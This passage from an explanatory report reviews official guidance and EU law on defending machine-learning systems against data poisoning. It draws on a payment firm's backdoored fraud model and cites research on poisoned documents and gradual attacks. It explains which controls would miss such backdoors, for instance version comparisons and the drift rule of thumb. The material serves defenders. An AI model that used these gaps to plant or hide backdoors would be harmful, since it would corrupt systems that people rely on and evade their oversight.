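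AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, security advice for its cloud customers, recommends keeping versions of data and models so that a firm can go back to a "known good model". To know which versions are good, the firm has to trace the data each one trained on. Restoring the previous version, 211, would leave the backdoor in place because that version trained on the same false labels.

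AWS also recommends comparing each new model with earlier ones on the same test data. On 20 June, that comparison would have shown nothing unusual, since versions 211 and 212 were both poisoned. The backdoor first appeared in version 172, so a comparison with version 171 could have revealed it, but only if the test data included correctly labelled frauds of €417.93.

If the supplier had been removing disputes since its first delivery two years ago, no clean version of the data would exist. The firm would have to repair the data before it could train a trustworthy model. Until then, it could use fixed rules and manual review, which would be slower and annoy more of its honest customers.

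### Official advice

The National Security Agency wrote its 2025 data-security sheet with CISA, the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The sheet is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

The NSA sheet covers three of the four controls. It recommends searching for anomalies before every training run and limiting access according to how sensitive the data is. For provenance, it recommends a signed, append-only ledger of changes to the data, in which whoever revises a dataset signs the revision. The organisation should check the database's certificate at each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. The sheet also recommends secure enclaves, a form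 of trusted hardware, but doesn't suggest repeating any training.

Suppliers are supposed to certify that their data is free of *known* compromised material. The company that delivered the disputes on 10 May could have certified this in good faith, because its managers didn't know what an employee had removed.

For web-crawled data, the agencies suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. They advise organisations not to use such data for now if they can't check it properly.

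Two other pieces of advice look weak against the attacks described earlier. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison, which helps against Phantom Transfer but not against Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents. The other is a rule of thumb that gradual changes in a model's behaviour probably come from drift and abrupt ones from an attack. A bank that followed this rule might have mistaken the slowly growing thefts in Paladini and colleagues' experiment for drift.

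*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy, is meant to provide a common vocabulary. Each type of attack has a number that firms could use to compare incidents, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning and NISTAML.024 for targeted poisoning. The categories mainly follow the attacker's goal, so a false backfill and a false bank record can have the same number even though different controls stop them. The index has no entry for moving an alias to an old, unaltered model. In June 2025, NIST announced that it would correct an error on the index's first page in a later edition.

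The taxonomy is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on what the system does.

OWASP gives more specific advice on access, recommending separate storage areas for outside data, data engineering and training, each open only to the people who work there. The statement in its guide that model signing lacks a standard has been out of date since OpenSSF published its specification in June 2025.

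### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the articles that bear on poisoning apply only to systems that the act classes as high-risk.

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | Not specified |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | Use training, validation and test data that meets set quality criteria | Whether to sign data or take digests |
| 12, logging | Make the system able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Whether to log changes to features or aliases |
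| 15, cybersecurity | Where appropriate, take measures against data and model poisoning | Which measures to take |

Article 15 deals with poisoning most directly. The text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, lists measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control" such attacks. A firm that could detect poisoning but not recover from it would therefore probably fall short. The same paragraph requires resilience against unauthorised third parties. It isn't clear that this covers an employee who misuses valid rights, but the duty to counter poisoning isn't limited to attacks by third parties. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* also mentions data and model poisoning but isn't legally binding.

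The logging duty may help an investigation less than it seems to. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the duty is meant to make the system's functioning traceable, but a log of live scores might satisfy it without recording who ran a backfill.

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended Article 10 keeps the quality criteria and moves the rules on using sensitive personal data to correct bias into a new article (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A revised Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with anyone who supplies its models, tools, services or components. The agreement must cover the information and help the provider needs to comply. A provider could use the agreement to require a digest with every delivery and prompt notice of any tampering. The rule exempts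 free, open-source components other than general-purpose models.

The Omnibus also postponed all these duties from the general date of 2 August 2026. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The EU said it postponed the duties because technical standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities.

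A system in use before the date the rules apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether retraining the same design on new data counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, a model that a firm retrains every month could stay exempt for years.

The payment firm's fraud model probably isn't high-risk under the act. The act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute treats financial fraud detection differently. According to Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, the European Commission's draft guidelines apply this exception if fraud detection is the system's main intended purpose. A firm that also used its fraud score to decide how much people may borrow could lose the exception.

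The credit-limit model would be high-risk if it assesses people, not companies. Both models use the 90-day chargeback count, so these articles would require the firm to protect that column for the credit-limit model but not for the other. In practice, protecting it for one model protects it for both. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act also places a general duty on payment firms to protect their data and computer systems.

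### How many organisations use these controls

There seems to be no public survey of how many organisations sign their training data, reject models without provenance, or repeat training runs. The available figures cover narrower questions, such as how many people know of bills of materials, how many image datasets include digests, and how many publishers of quantized models disclose their build settings.

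These figures measure awareness or publication, not whether anyone checks the records. A useful survey would ask organisations whether any program rejects unsigned models, and when they last tested that it does.
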